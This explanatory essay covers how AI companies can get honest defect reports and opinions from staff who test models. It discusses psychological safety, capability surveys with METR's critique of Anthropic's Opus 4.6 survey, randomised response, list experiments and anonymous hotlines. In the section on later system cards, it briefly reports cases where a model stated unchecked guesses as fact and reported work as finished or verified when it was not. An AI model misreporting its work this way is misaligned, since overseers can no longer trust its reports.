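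Peter Cappelli, Liat Eldor and Michal Hodor argued in 2023 that very high psychological safety harms routine work. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli says that nobody wants a nurse to try something different when giving medicine. As a remedy, he and his colleagues recommend collective accountability, in which a team answers together for its results.

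The paper's evidence for a downturn in performance is thin. Psych Safety's critique, *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, points out that in the three studies that give a figure, performance begins to fall only among the 3% or fewer of people or teams with the highest safety scores. In the paper's own supporting models, six of the seven outcomes also curve the wrong way for a downturn. The critics work in the field and have an interest in defending psychological safety, but anyone can check their points against the paper. They accept that the paper's study of a retail chain is stronger. In stores with little accountability, more safety went with worse service and lower sales per hour.

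Even if Cappelli is right, the finding would apply to only part of a tester's job. Running the same 300 scripted prompts on every version is routine work, and testers should follow the script, but looking for a failure that nobody has thought of is not routine. Psych Safety's *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough* summarises a 2015 meta-analysis by Sanner and Bunderson, who argue that the benefits of psychological safety depend on how much complexity, creativity and making sense of things a task involves.

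Edmondson has also complained that managers misuse the idea. In a 2025 article for the Harvard Business Review, Edmondson and Kerrissey corrected six misreadings. Psychological safety doesn't mean being nice, getting one's way or being safe from layoffs. It doesn't conflict with high standards, a company can't create it by policy, and it needn't start at the top. As Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* quotes them, a group builds it "interaction by interaction". (Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* notes that both women disclosed paid consulting work for companies that they discuss.)

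The first two corrections matter most in testing. A channel full of kind words about the memory feature isn't safe if nobody can mention the leak. A manager can hear a tester out, launch anyway and explain why without making the team unsafe. High standards can even make people more willing to speak up. In the 1999 paper, Edmondson quotes a hospital nurse who said that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

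### Safe for crashes, unsafe for politics

A team that reports every crash within the hour can still keep quiet about a politically slanted joke, because complaining about the joke, unlike reporting a crash, seems to reveal how the tester votes.

An average score on Edmondson's scale can hide this. Suppose a testing team scores 6 out of 7 on six of the statements, after reversing the negative ones so that a high score always means safe, but scores 2 on the statement about rejecting people for being different. The average is 5.4, slightly above the 5.25 that Edmondson found in the furniture company's teams, so a manager who sees only the average would see no problem. Averaging across testers hides the problem in the same way when nine who share the majority's politics feel safe and the tenth doesn't.

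The audience for a report matters too. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes Edmondson as saying that psychological safety is "very much a local phenomenon", belonging to a group of perhaps four to 20 people. A crash report usually stays within such a group. A report of political bias may reach the policy, legal and communications staff, and perhaps everyone who can search the bug tracker. In the Novartis trial, Castro and colleagues found that the meetings made people feel safer in their team but no more able to speak their mind in the organisation as a whole. A good team lead may therefore do little to reassure a tester who worries about what people outside the team will say. The lead could probably help her more by filing reports of political bias under the team's name, so that outsiders can't tell who noticed the problem.

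### Who is on the team

Even candid testers can't report a defect they don't recognise. Suppose a model gets one region's customs insultingly wrong, and only people who know the region would notice. Each tester who knows the region has a 50% chance of encountering the error during testing. The table shows the chance that at least one person in a team of ten reports it.

| Testers who know the region | Reporting rate 25% | Reporting rate 90% |
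|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 23% | 70% |
| Six | 55% | 97% |

If nobody on the team knows the region, the company has to recruit testers who do. Once it has two, making it easier for them to speak up does more than adding four others who will mostly keep quiet, and is probably cheaper.

Picking testers at random won't reliably produce two who share a minority view. If 12% of a company's staff hold the view, 28% of random teams of ten will have nobody who holds it, and another 38% will have exactly one. That person will be in a poor position to speak because she has no ally. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says that a majority draws its power from being unanimous. One person who challenges it frees others to disagree, even if that person is wrong. So a company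 should try to recruit at least two testers for any viewpoint it cares about.

Nemeth also warns against using demographics as a substitute for opinions. She says a president's cabinet may mix sexes and races while everyone in it thinks alike, because the president chose them for loyalty. A testing team drawn from five countries may likewise consist entirely of engineers who went to similar universities and read the same websites. A company can vary roles and regions fairly easily by borrowing people from sales, customer support and foreign offices. Political views are harder to vary, since staff may not want to tell their employer how they vote. The company can ask for volunteers from every side who think the model treats their side unfairly. It can also pay outside testers who have already stated their views to a polling firm.

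Recruiting people with different perspectives and making it safe for them to speak probably work best together. The Executive Advisory's *What Is Psychological Safety* (2025) describes research on drug-development teams in which a wider range of expertise was associated with better performance when psychological safety was high. That is one study in one industry, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above. If a company hires someone for her unusual perspective but makes it risky for her to share it, the company loses most of the benefit.

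### What a team lead can do

**The leader should speak last.** Members of one management team told Edmondson that people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought. They have less to go on if the leader hasn't spoken. The evidence for this practice is mostly anecdotal. Edmondson and Kerrissey point to John F. Kennedy, whose advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. He then restructured how they advised him, and they were more candid during the Cuban missile crisis. This is weak evidence, because it compares one president in two different crises. But the practice costs nothing, and it works better if everyone writes down a view before the meeting, because otherwise people will follow the second most senior person in the room.

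In a **premortem**, team members assume that their project has already failed and write down plausible reasons. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends the exercise for making it safe for people with doubts to speak. The customer support worker in the memory example could write that the company withdrew the feature because it told customers about users' private lives. She wouldn't have to say that this had happened to her, or that she had answered "not so far" when an engineer asked.

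Researchers have tested the premortem mostly for other purposes. Gandhi (2021) used it in studies of overconfidence, in which people predicted basketball results or set themselves health goals. Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment in which teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Observers counted the risks people raised and the times they built on or criticised one another's ideas. None of the participants in these studies had seen a real defect and kept quiet about it, so the case for using premortems in testing rests more on Klein's reasoning than on the experiments. A team that uses the premortem should turn each imagined failure into a test, because a real observation presented as a guess is easy to ignore.

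**Real dissent is preferable to assigned dissent.** Some teams ask one member to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which Nemeth compared this with genuine disagreement. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each read arguments that she thought came from other members of her group but that the experimenters had written. In one condition participants believed that a dissenter sincerely favoured a higher award, and in another that he had been asked to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical, so any difference had to come from those beliefs. Nemeth concluded that role-played dissent doesn't make people think seriously about the alternative, and that it can leave them more attached to their original view.

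Other researchers have found that an assigned critic helps, but less than someone who actually disagrees. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the start searched for information less one-sidedly than groups with a devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing option. A team that has already announced a launch date is similarly tempted to keep to it.

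All of these experiments concern arguments, but a tester can produce evidence. If a manager assigns someone to look for political slant in both directions and she finds a conversation in which the model is plainly unfair, the assignment doesn't make that conversation weaker evidence. The assignment also protects her, because she can say she was only doing her job. It protects her less when the team argues about how serious the slant is, because her colleagues may discount her view as one she was asked to hold.

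After a failure, the team should hold a **blameless review**, in which they look for what made the mistake easy to make and hard to catch, not for someone to punish. The hospital study supports this only indirectly, since the most open unit also had a manager whom staff may have liked for other reasons. The practice should still help testers who keep quiet to protect a colleague, since their reports are less likely to hurt him. "Blameless" should cover honest mistakes and late reports but not misconduct. Edmondson and Kerrissey say leaders should still punish bullying and unethical behaviour.

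**Testers should see problems fixed quickly.** Sherf and his colleagues found that people speak up more when they think they have influence, and a prompt fix is good evidence of influence. Edmondson's 1999 results are more mixed. She asked whether members thought their team could achieve its goals, on the theory that people admit errors only if they expect the team to do something useful with the information. After she controlled for psychological safety, this confidence no longer predicted members' own descriptions of their learning behaviour, though it still predicted outsiders' ratings of it.

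AI companies have published little about how they answer individual reports from staff. A fairly close example is OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause internal access to a long-running model after staff use had revealed failures. Everyone using the model would have noticed the pause, but individual testers wouldn't have learned from it what their own reports had changed. A team lead can show them with a weekly post listing what people reported, what the team fixed and what it decided to leave alone, with a reason for each. She should ask testers before naming them, because a tester may be happy to take credit for finding a crash but not want her name beside a complaint about the vice-president's feature.

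## How to ask staff what they think of a model

Some testers don't share their doubts until somebody asks. A company that asks has to decide how to word the question, who will see the answers and what to do with unexpected ones. Anthropic had to make these decisions in early 2026, when it surveyed 16 staff to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, later reviewed the survey in detail, so outsiders probably know more about it than about any other staff survey at an AI company.

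### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores on automated tests below which the company could safely say that a model fell short of the threshold. In one test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Because the tests were no longer much use, the company based its decision mainly on the survey.

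The 16 survey respondents judged whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, run commands and keep notes) had a more than 50% chance of making Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five directly. Several had given other answers that seemed to contradict their verdict, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely improved their own productivity. According to Anthropic, each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company concluded that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It didn't report contacting the other 11.

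Anyone who reads that far into the system card can find the first answers, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, gives only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was also slightly wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, though the company thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to write that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

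### What METR criticised

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focuses on the answers staff could choose from. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 49% chance. Suppose 11 of the 16 staff privately put the chance at 2% and five put it at 40%. The average is about 14%, which few people would call very low, yet the survey would record that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant flaw because Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low.

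METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, especially if they had to guess what a model they had hardly used could do with better tools. Anthropic was aware of part of this problem. Its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. They were more typical but had less experience with what the model could do.

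Some of the survey's wording suggested that "no" was the expected answer. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the safety level linked to the threshold. The key question was in a table about abilities that a new researcher would have but that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the selective follow-up could also push answers towards "no", since people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It rated the framing, the follow-up and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

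The small number of respondents matters more when generalising to the whole company. If Anthropic had picked 16 staff at random and none had said yes, as many as 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. With 120 people and no yes answers, that limit would fall to 2.5%. The initial result, five yes answers out of 16, is compatible with anything from about 11% to 59% of staff thinking that the model met the threshold or soon would.

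METR also objected to the question itself. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while people only set the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though no model could fully replace a researcher. Anthropic's question would not have covered that risk even if all sixteen answers had been honest.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, months after release, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

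### Pressure or misunderstanding

The published evidence points more to misunderstanding than to pressure as the reason the five employees changed their minds, though it doesn't rule out pressure. Their other answers contradicted their verdicts before anybody contacted them. They had also given an unwelcome answer on a form that hinted at the welcome one, and Anthropic evidently knew who had said what, since it could contact them afterwards. Frightened staff would have been more likely to pick "unlikely" in the first place. A "yes" also had smaller consequences than it might seem, because Anthropic had already decided to write the risk assessment that crossing the threshold would require. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of them.

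However, contacting only one side distorts the result even when nobody feels pressure. Suppose a company surveys 100 staff, 20 of whom think a model has crossed a threshold. The question is confusing, and 15% of people on each side misread it and give the opposite answer. The company gets 29 yes answers, of which 12 are mistakes. It talks to all 29 people and corrects the mistakes, which leaves 17. But it never contacts the three people who think the model has crossed the threshold and answered no by mistake, so it reports 17 instead of 20. If one in four of the 17 also backs down during an awkward conversation, it reports about 13.

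### How Anthropic's later surveys differed

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a survey of 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic published these first answers without following them up, but said it suspected the numbers would go down after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for Opus 4.6.

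That suspicion rests on weak evidence. For Opus 4.6 the company had talked only to people who said yes, so the number of yes answers could only stay the same or fall. Clarifying the question with all 18 might have lowered the number, but it might also have revealed someone who had answered no because they misread the question.

The two surveys also gave nearly the same result. Five of 16 people gave an answer other than "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave a comparable answer for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the newer model's improvement on many benchmarks as a striking leap, so more people should have said yes if the question measured capability well. But the company may have asked different people, and with so few of them, chance could easily have hidden a real rise.

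Anthropic gave the Mythos survey less weight, partly because its policy had changed. The new threshold was whether a model could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wrote that the survey results were consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. A contributor to *Claude Mythos the System Card* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, agreed that they obviously were, but asked why that was the question. This is a good objection because the same results may also be consistent with a model that is very close to being able to replace one.

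The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a longer survey about Mythos Preview. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, staff gave the model near-even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and expected it to manage well-defined ones of the same length. Most didn't expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher. Separate questions like these make it less likely that two people will give the same answer while thinking of different thresholds.

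By June, the company was relying mainly on other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the most significant factor was that staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The company supported this with examples from 886 recorded uses. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't.

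The general judgement, unlike the recorded uses, still depends on what staff are willing to say. For Mythos Preview, the executive in charge of the safety policy made that judgement by talking to employees and watching them work. This avoids the faults of a badly worded form, but a junior researcher may find it harder to contradict a senior executive in conversation than on a form.

### When people are honestly wrong

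Not every wrong answer is falsification, and anonymity does nothing to correct a sincere mistake.

Honest errors about AI can be large. In early 2025, METR timed 16 experienced software developers on their own projects, with and without AI. The developers had no obvious reason to flatter the tools, yet they believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time when they had taken about 19% longer. METR (2026) describes this as an overestimate of 40 percentage points.

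METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value people produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Respondents can give both answers sincerely. For example, a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour when it would once have taken a week. But if the project didn't need a dashboard, she might not have built one without AI.

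In Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey, estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take without AI. That would exaggerate the benefit, because they now choose more of the tasks that AI does quickly.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier study and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, a company could get better answers by telling respondents about the earlier error before they start. But this would also tell them which way to adjust their answers, so it would be better to give the warning to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups' answers.

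METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed more output rather than more valuable output. The survey as a whole also needs caution, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

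People under pressure to reach a convenient conclusion may sincerely believe it, an error that falls between lying and innocent misjudgement. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Drake Thomas of Anthropic describes how hard it is to trust a company's view of a messy question "whose answer you have pressures to think should resolve in your favor". Thomas suggested having an AI model check such judgements against confidential evidence, and the researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that he would like to see how the model handled deliberately unreasonable summaries. A staff survey can include a similar control by asking about an older model that plainly can't do the job. If several people say it can, they have probably misunderstood the question.

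A company can estimate how much of the error in staff feedback is falsification by randomly giving half its staff a form with their names on it and the other half an anonymous one. Suppose that staff who give their names say on average that AI saves them 30% of their time, anonymous staff say 22%, and timed tasks show a saving of 5%. About eight points of the exaggeration then come from wanting to please somebody, and the other 17 are honest error. If staff don't trust the anonymous form, they will exaggerate on it too, and the company will underestimate falsification.

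### Writing a better questionnaire

**Neutral wording** has to cover the survey's title, introduction and answer options as well as the question. METR didn't object to telling staff what a survey was for, and people deserve to know. The company can say it will use the answers to help decide which safeguards a model needs, without saying which decision it expects.

| Part of the survey | Wording that steers | A more neutral version |
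|---|---|---|
| Title | Survey to rule out the higher safety level | Survey on research work with this model |
| Capability question | Which abilities do we not expect to see? | Which of these tasks could the model do without help? |
| Political slant | Did you find any bias against our users? | Did the model treat the left or the right less fairly, each at different times, or neither? |
| Defects | The model is ready to launch. Do you agree? | What is the most serious problem you saw, if any? |

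Every question about defects needs an "I didn't test this" option. Without one, an employee who never asked the model about politics will probably report that it isn't politically slanted, and the company will count her answer as evidence.

**Numerical probabilities** solve the problem of the 50% box. METR suggested either adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. A good question about a capability threshold might read: "Suppose a team spends three months improving the tools around this model but doesn't retrain it. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the model could then do all the work of a new researcher in your group, with no more supervision than a new researcher gets?" Without the last clause, two people could agree on what the model can do with help and still disagree about whether that counts. Some of Anthropic's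 respondents, for example, had credited the model with finishing a week's work in under a day with "some human handholding".

The form should also ask how many hours each person spent with the model and which version they used. Anthropic's Risk Report mentions that some of the use its respondents described did not involve the final version. An answer of 5% from someone who used the final version for 60 hours is more informative than the same answer from someone who tried an early version twice.

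**People should answer before they discuss the question.** Polls in a chat channel can make this hard because some show the running total or the voters' names. Discussion is still valuable afterwards. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets people who are persuaded by a good argument change their minds without doing so in front of their boss.

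**Everyone should get the same follow-up.** If some answers show that people misread the question, the company can send all 16 respondents the same clarified version. Somebody with no stake in the result should send it, and the message shouldn't mention anyone's first answer. Emailing 16 people is hardly more work than emailing five. In a survey of several hundred, the company could instead contact a random sample from each side.

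**The first answers belong beside the revised ones.** A reader can then see how many people changed their minds and in which direction. For Opus 4.6, the result would have fitted in two rows:

| First answer | Staff | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | No follow-up reported |
| Likely within three months (3) or possible already (2) | 5 | Four below 50%, one gave no direct answer |

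It would help to decide before the survey what result would change the company's mind. Anthropic had no fixed rule for the Opus 4.6 survey. It expected that a model over the threshold would draw many yes answers from most parts of the company, but it's unclear whether five out of 16 counts as "many". A company that decides this after seeing the answers will be tempted to decide in its own favour. A better rule would be that someone outside the product team looks more closely if the average probability is above 10% or any single answer is above 50%.

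Whom to ask depends on the question. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much value AI adds, because they are closer to decisions about what the tools are worth. That advice could backfire for defects that are awkward to report, because managers usually spend less time with the model than testers do and are more likely to have a bonus that depends on the launch.

### Confidential, anonymous and nearly anonymous

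A survey is anonymous if nobody can find out who gave each answer, and confidential if someone knows but promises not to tell. Companies often use the two words interchangeably, but a tester deciding whether to criticize a vice-president's feature needs to know which kind of survey she is taking.

Anonymity makes follow-up difficult. If Anthropic's survey had been anonymous, the company couldn't have contacted the five people whose answers looked contradictory. An outside interviewer who holds the names and passes on only the answers is a reasonable compromise. Another is to give each respondent a random code, so that she can log in under it later to read and answer further questions. (A standing hotline needs similar arrangements, but has to keep them working all year.)

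A form without names may still identify people. Suppose 120 staff answer a survey that asks which of eight teams, two offices and three length-of-service bands they belong to. There are 48 possible combinations. Even if staff are equally likely to fall into any of them, about ten people will be the only respondent with their combination, and anyone with a staff list can work out who they are. If only 16 people answer, the expected number is about 12. A survey that small should not ask for any of these details unless they are essential.

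Employers often try to keep answers anonymous by hiding the results for any group smaller than, say, five, but subtraction can reveal them. If six out of 20 testers say the model isn't ready, and a separate chart shows that four of the 17 engineers said so, then two of the three people who aren't engineers must have said it. The rule also doesn't protect a larger group whose members all give the same answer. When all nine members of a team report the same concern, their manager knows what each of them said, though they can at least see that their colleagues share it.

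Free-text answers are even harder to disguise. The customer support worker in the memory example could leave out her name, but anyone who knows about her sister's divorce would recognise her account of what the assistant wrote. The person running the survey can paraphrase comments before passing them on and let respondents check the paraphrase. The form should state who will see the original text and whether the survey software records logins or IP addresses.

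### Letting a die protect the answer

A company can also ask a sensitive question in such a way that it never learns anyone's true answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method, randomised response, in 1965. In one common version, each person rolls a die in private and follows these rules:

- On a 1, say yes, whatever the truth.
- On a 6, say no, whatever the truth.
- On a 2, 3, 4 or 5, answer truthfully.

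Suppose the question is "Have you noticed the assistant bring up private matters at the wrong moment, and not reported it?" A tester who says yes can always claim that she rolled a 1. Nobody knows which answers the die produced, but the company knows how many to expect. If π is the true share of people who have kept quiet, then

share saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 40% say yes, π = (0.40 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.35, so about 35% of staff have noticed the problem and kept quiet.

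The die adds noise, and the standard error shows how much. For a random sample of n people it is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ n) ÷ (4/6)

which comes to about 7 percentage points with 120 staff and 18 with 16. At the 95% confidence level, the true share is therefore somewhere between 22% and 48% if 120 people answered. With 16 people, the range runs from zero to about 71%, so the survey has found out almost nothing. An ordinary question with honest answers would have a standard error of only 4.4 points with 120 people. To do as well with the die, the company would need about 285.

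The company can use the result to estimate the reporting rate, which it can't do from a bug tracker alone. Suppose the 120 people are a random sample from a company of 1,200 where 140 staff have reported the fault. If 35% of all staff, or 420 people, noticed it and kept quiet, the reporting rate is 140 out of 560. That is 25%, or between roughly 20% and 35% allowing for the standard error. Even at the top of that range, most people who saw the fault said nothing. The company wouldn't know who they were, but it would know that it had to make reporting safer.

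The protection is only partial. In this example, a person who says yes has about a 73% chance of having kept quiet, compared with 35% for someone picked at random. The protection also weakens with repetition. If the company asks the same people the same question every week for ten weeks, someone who has kept quiet will say yes about eight times, and someone who hasn't will say yes about twice. The die also has to be a physical one, because staff have no reason to trust a virtual die on a company website, which could easily record what they rolled.

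People must also follow the rules, and some don't. If a tenth of staff always say no because they won't risk a yes, the share saying yes falls from 40% to 36%, and the estimate falls from 35% to 29%.

Randomised response reduced false answers only slightly in studies that checked it against known facts. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled studies in which the researchers already knew the truth about each person, for example from official records. On average, about 38% of people gave a false answer under randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

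Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro got better results in a 2016 study. They surveyed people in Mississippi who had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment and compared the answers with the official count. When they asked directly, far too few people admitted to voting against the amendment. Randomised response was among the methods that came closest to the real result.

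Leslie John and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2018 that randomised response can backfire by producing lower estimates than a direct question. Some of the estimates were below zero, which is impossible. People with nothing to hide were reluctant to say yes when the die required it, because they feared it would be taken as a confession. A tester who has reported every defect she has seen may likewise not want to say that she has been hiding one. The instructions should explain why an innocent person sometimes has to say yes, and a short practice round on a harmless question would show whether staff understand.

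### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment needs no die. The company divides staff at random into two groups and asks everyone how many of the statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The first group gets four harmless statements:

- I used the model on a phone this week.
- I asked it to write code.
- I used it in a language other than English.
- I used it before nine in the morning.

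The second group gets the same four statements plus a fifth: "I noticed a serious problem with it and didn't report it." If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second group's is 2.25, the difference of 0.35 means about 35% of staff have kept quiet about a problem. Nobody has had to admit it individually, because a count of three could refer to any three of the statements.

The exception is a person who agrees with all five statements, who must either answer "five", which reveals her view, or lie. The harmless statements should therefore be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them. Including some that people rarely agree with together helps, and also makes the counts vary less.

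List experiments are easy to explain but imprecise, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to the counts. The table compares standard errors when the true share is 35% and the count of harmless statements has a standard deviation of one.

| Method | 16 staff | 120 staff | 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, honest answers | 12 points | 4 points | 1.5 points |
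| Randomised response | 18 points | 7 points | 2 points |
| List experiment | 53 points | 19 points | 7 points |

A list experiment with 1,000 people is therefore about as precise as the die method with 120. Few testing teams are anywhere near that size, though the entire staff of a large AI company might be.

In the Mississippi study, the list experiment was more accurate than the direct question but less accurate than randomised response. In 2020, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions were usually off by less than ten percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all. A list experiment with 120 staff would be unlikely to detect a gap that small.

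Timothy Frye and colleagues also used list experiments to study the kind of preference falsification Kuran wrote about. In early 2015, they tested whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting Vladimir Putin. They estimated his real support at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. Fear may not explain the whole gap, because the longer list also seemed to lower estimates slightly in similar experiments on statements nobody had reason to lie about. A company using a list experiment should include a harmless test of this kind, such as whether staff have used the model in the past month, and compare the result with its records.

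These findings suggest a rough rule for choosing a method. With 120 staff and a true share of 35%, the die gives a more accurate result than a direct question only if the direct result would be off by more than about five points. With 16 staff, the direct result would have to be off by more than 15 points. Fear of mentioning a vice-president's favourite feature could well distort answers that much, but the estimate from a die survey of 16 people would still have a range of 70 points. An outside interviewer who speaks to all 16 in confidence would learn more, including what the problem is.

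## How to run an anonymous reporting channel

A standing anonymous channel, or hotline, lets a tester report a defect that is awkward to raise when she notices it, instead of waiting for the company's next survey. Whoever receives the report will probably have questions, and the channel lets her answer them without giving her name.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose the customer support worker in the memory example decides, nine days before launch, to report what the assistant wrote about her sister's divorce.

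Her laptop can give her away before she has typed a word. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) promises that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" when somebody reports anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line. That promise covers the hotline's records, but an employer's network may separately log that her laptop opened the hotline's page at 4.12 on Tuesday afternoon. She is safer using her own phone and her own connection, and the company should tell staff so. (Even a private phone has limits. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the researchers it fired in October, as Constantin noted.)

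The conversation itself is the best evidence of a defect, but attaching it can identify the tester. Anyone who can search the assistant's logs can find out whose session it was, and one quoted sentence may be enough. The tester can instead describe the steps and let the person who receives the report repeat them with invented details.

A tester's writing style can also identify her. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues showed that software could pick the author of an anonymous text out of 100,000 bloggers about 20% of the time. Picking one out of twenty testers is much easier, and a colleague who reads her messages every day may need no software. Asking the company's own model to rewrite the report could disguise her style, but it would leave a copy in the company's logs under her name. A form with tick boxes and short answers reveals less of her style.

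A report is also easier to trace when fewer people could have seen the defect. Suppose only two of the twenty people testing the memory feature write to customers. If her report mentions a customer, the vice-president has a 50% chance of guessing who wrote it. If she writes only that the assistant put a personal detail from an earlier conversation into a message for somebody else, any of the twenty could have written it.

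The person who receives the report should understand model failures and gain nothing from the launch. These requirements conflict, because the company's expert on the memory feature is probably the engineer who built it. The recipient can ask him a general question without showing him the report.

As with a coded survey, the reporter can usually log in again to answer questions. Her answers can expose her as easily as the report itself can, so the receiver should ask a question like "Which customer was it?" only if the answer would change what the company does. The form should also let her reply that she can't answer without identifying herself.

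Existing deadlines for replying to someone who files a report are too long for a product launch. The table compares OpenAI's policy with California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models (SB 53) and the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive.

| Rule | First reply | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for misconduct | Within two business days, as an aim | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances |
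| OpenAI, for AI safety concerns | No deadline | When the review ends |
| SB 53 | No separate deadline | Every month |
| EU directive, for internal channels | Within seven days | Within three months |

None of these guarantees a tester a full answer before a launch nine days away. A hotline for testers needs a deadline tied to the launch date. For example, the receiver could acknowledge the report the next working day and try to reproduce the defect within three days, and the person who decides on the launch could be required to answer in writing before it goes ahead.

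Even a successful report can expose the tester who made it. If the engineers hear that somebody complained to the hotline, they will start guessing who it was. The person who receives the report can avoid this by asking a tester on another team to check the behavior in question, such as how the assistant handles old personal details. The second tester then files an ordinary ticket with a transcript from the new test. This won't work for a defect that nobody else can reproduce.

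When the company closes a report, it should tell the reporter whether it fixed the defect, decided to leave it alone or couldn't reproduce it, and why. Otherwise she may conclude that reporting is pointless and stop doing it, even though the channel is anonymous.

### What aviation and corporate hotlines have found

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

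The system is confidential rather than anonymous. Pilots give their names so that NASA's analysts can phone them with questions. NASA then removes the names from its records and sends each pilot a dated receipt, which she can use to claim limited immunity. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she reported within ten days and the breach was unintentional. The waiver doesn't apply if there was a crime or an accident, if the case raises doubts about her competence, or if the FAA has found another violation in the past five years.

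An AI company could offer its testers something similar. Testers sometimes find a defect by breaking a rule, for instance by pasting real customer records into a test version, and they may hide the defect to hide the breach. A promise to waive discipline for honest breaches would help them, but it would do less for the customer support worker, who has broken no rule and worries about what the vice-president will think of her.

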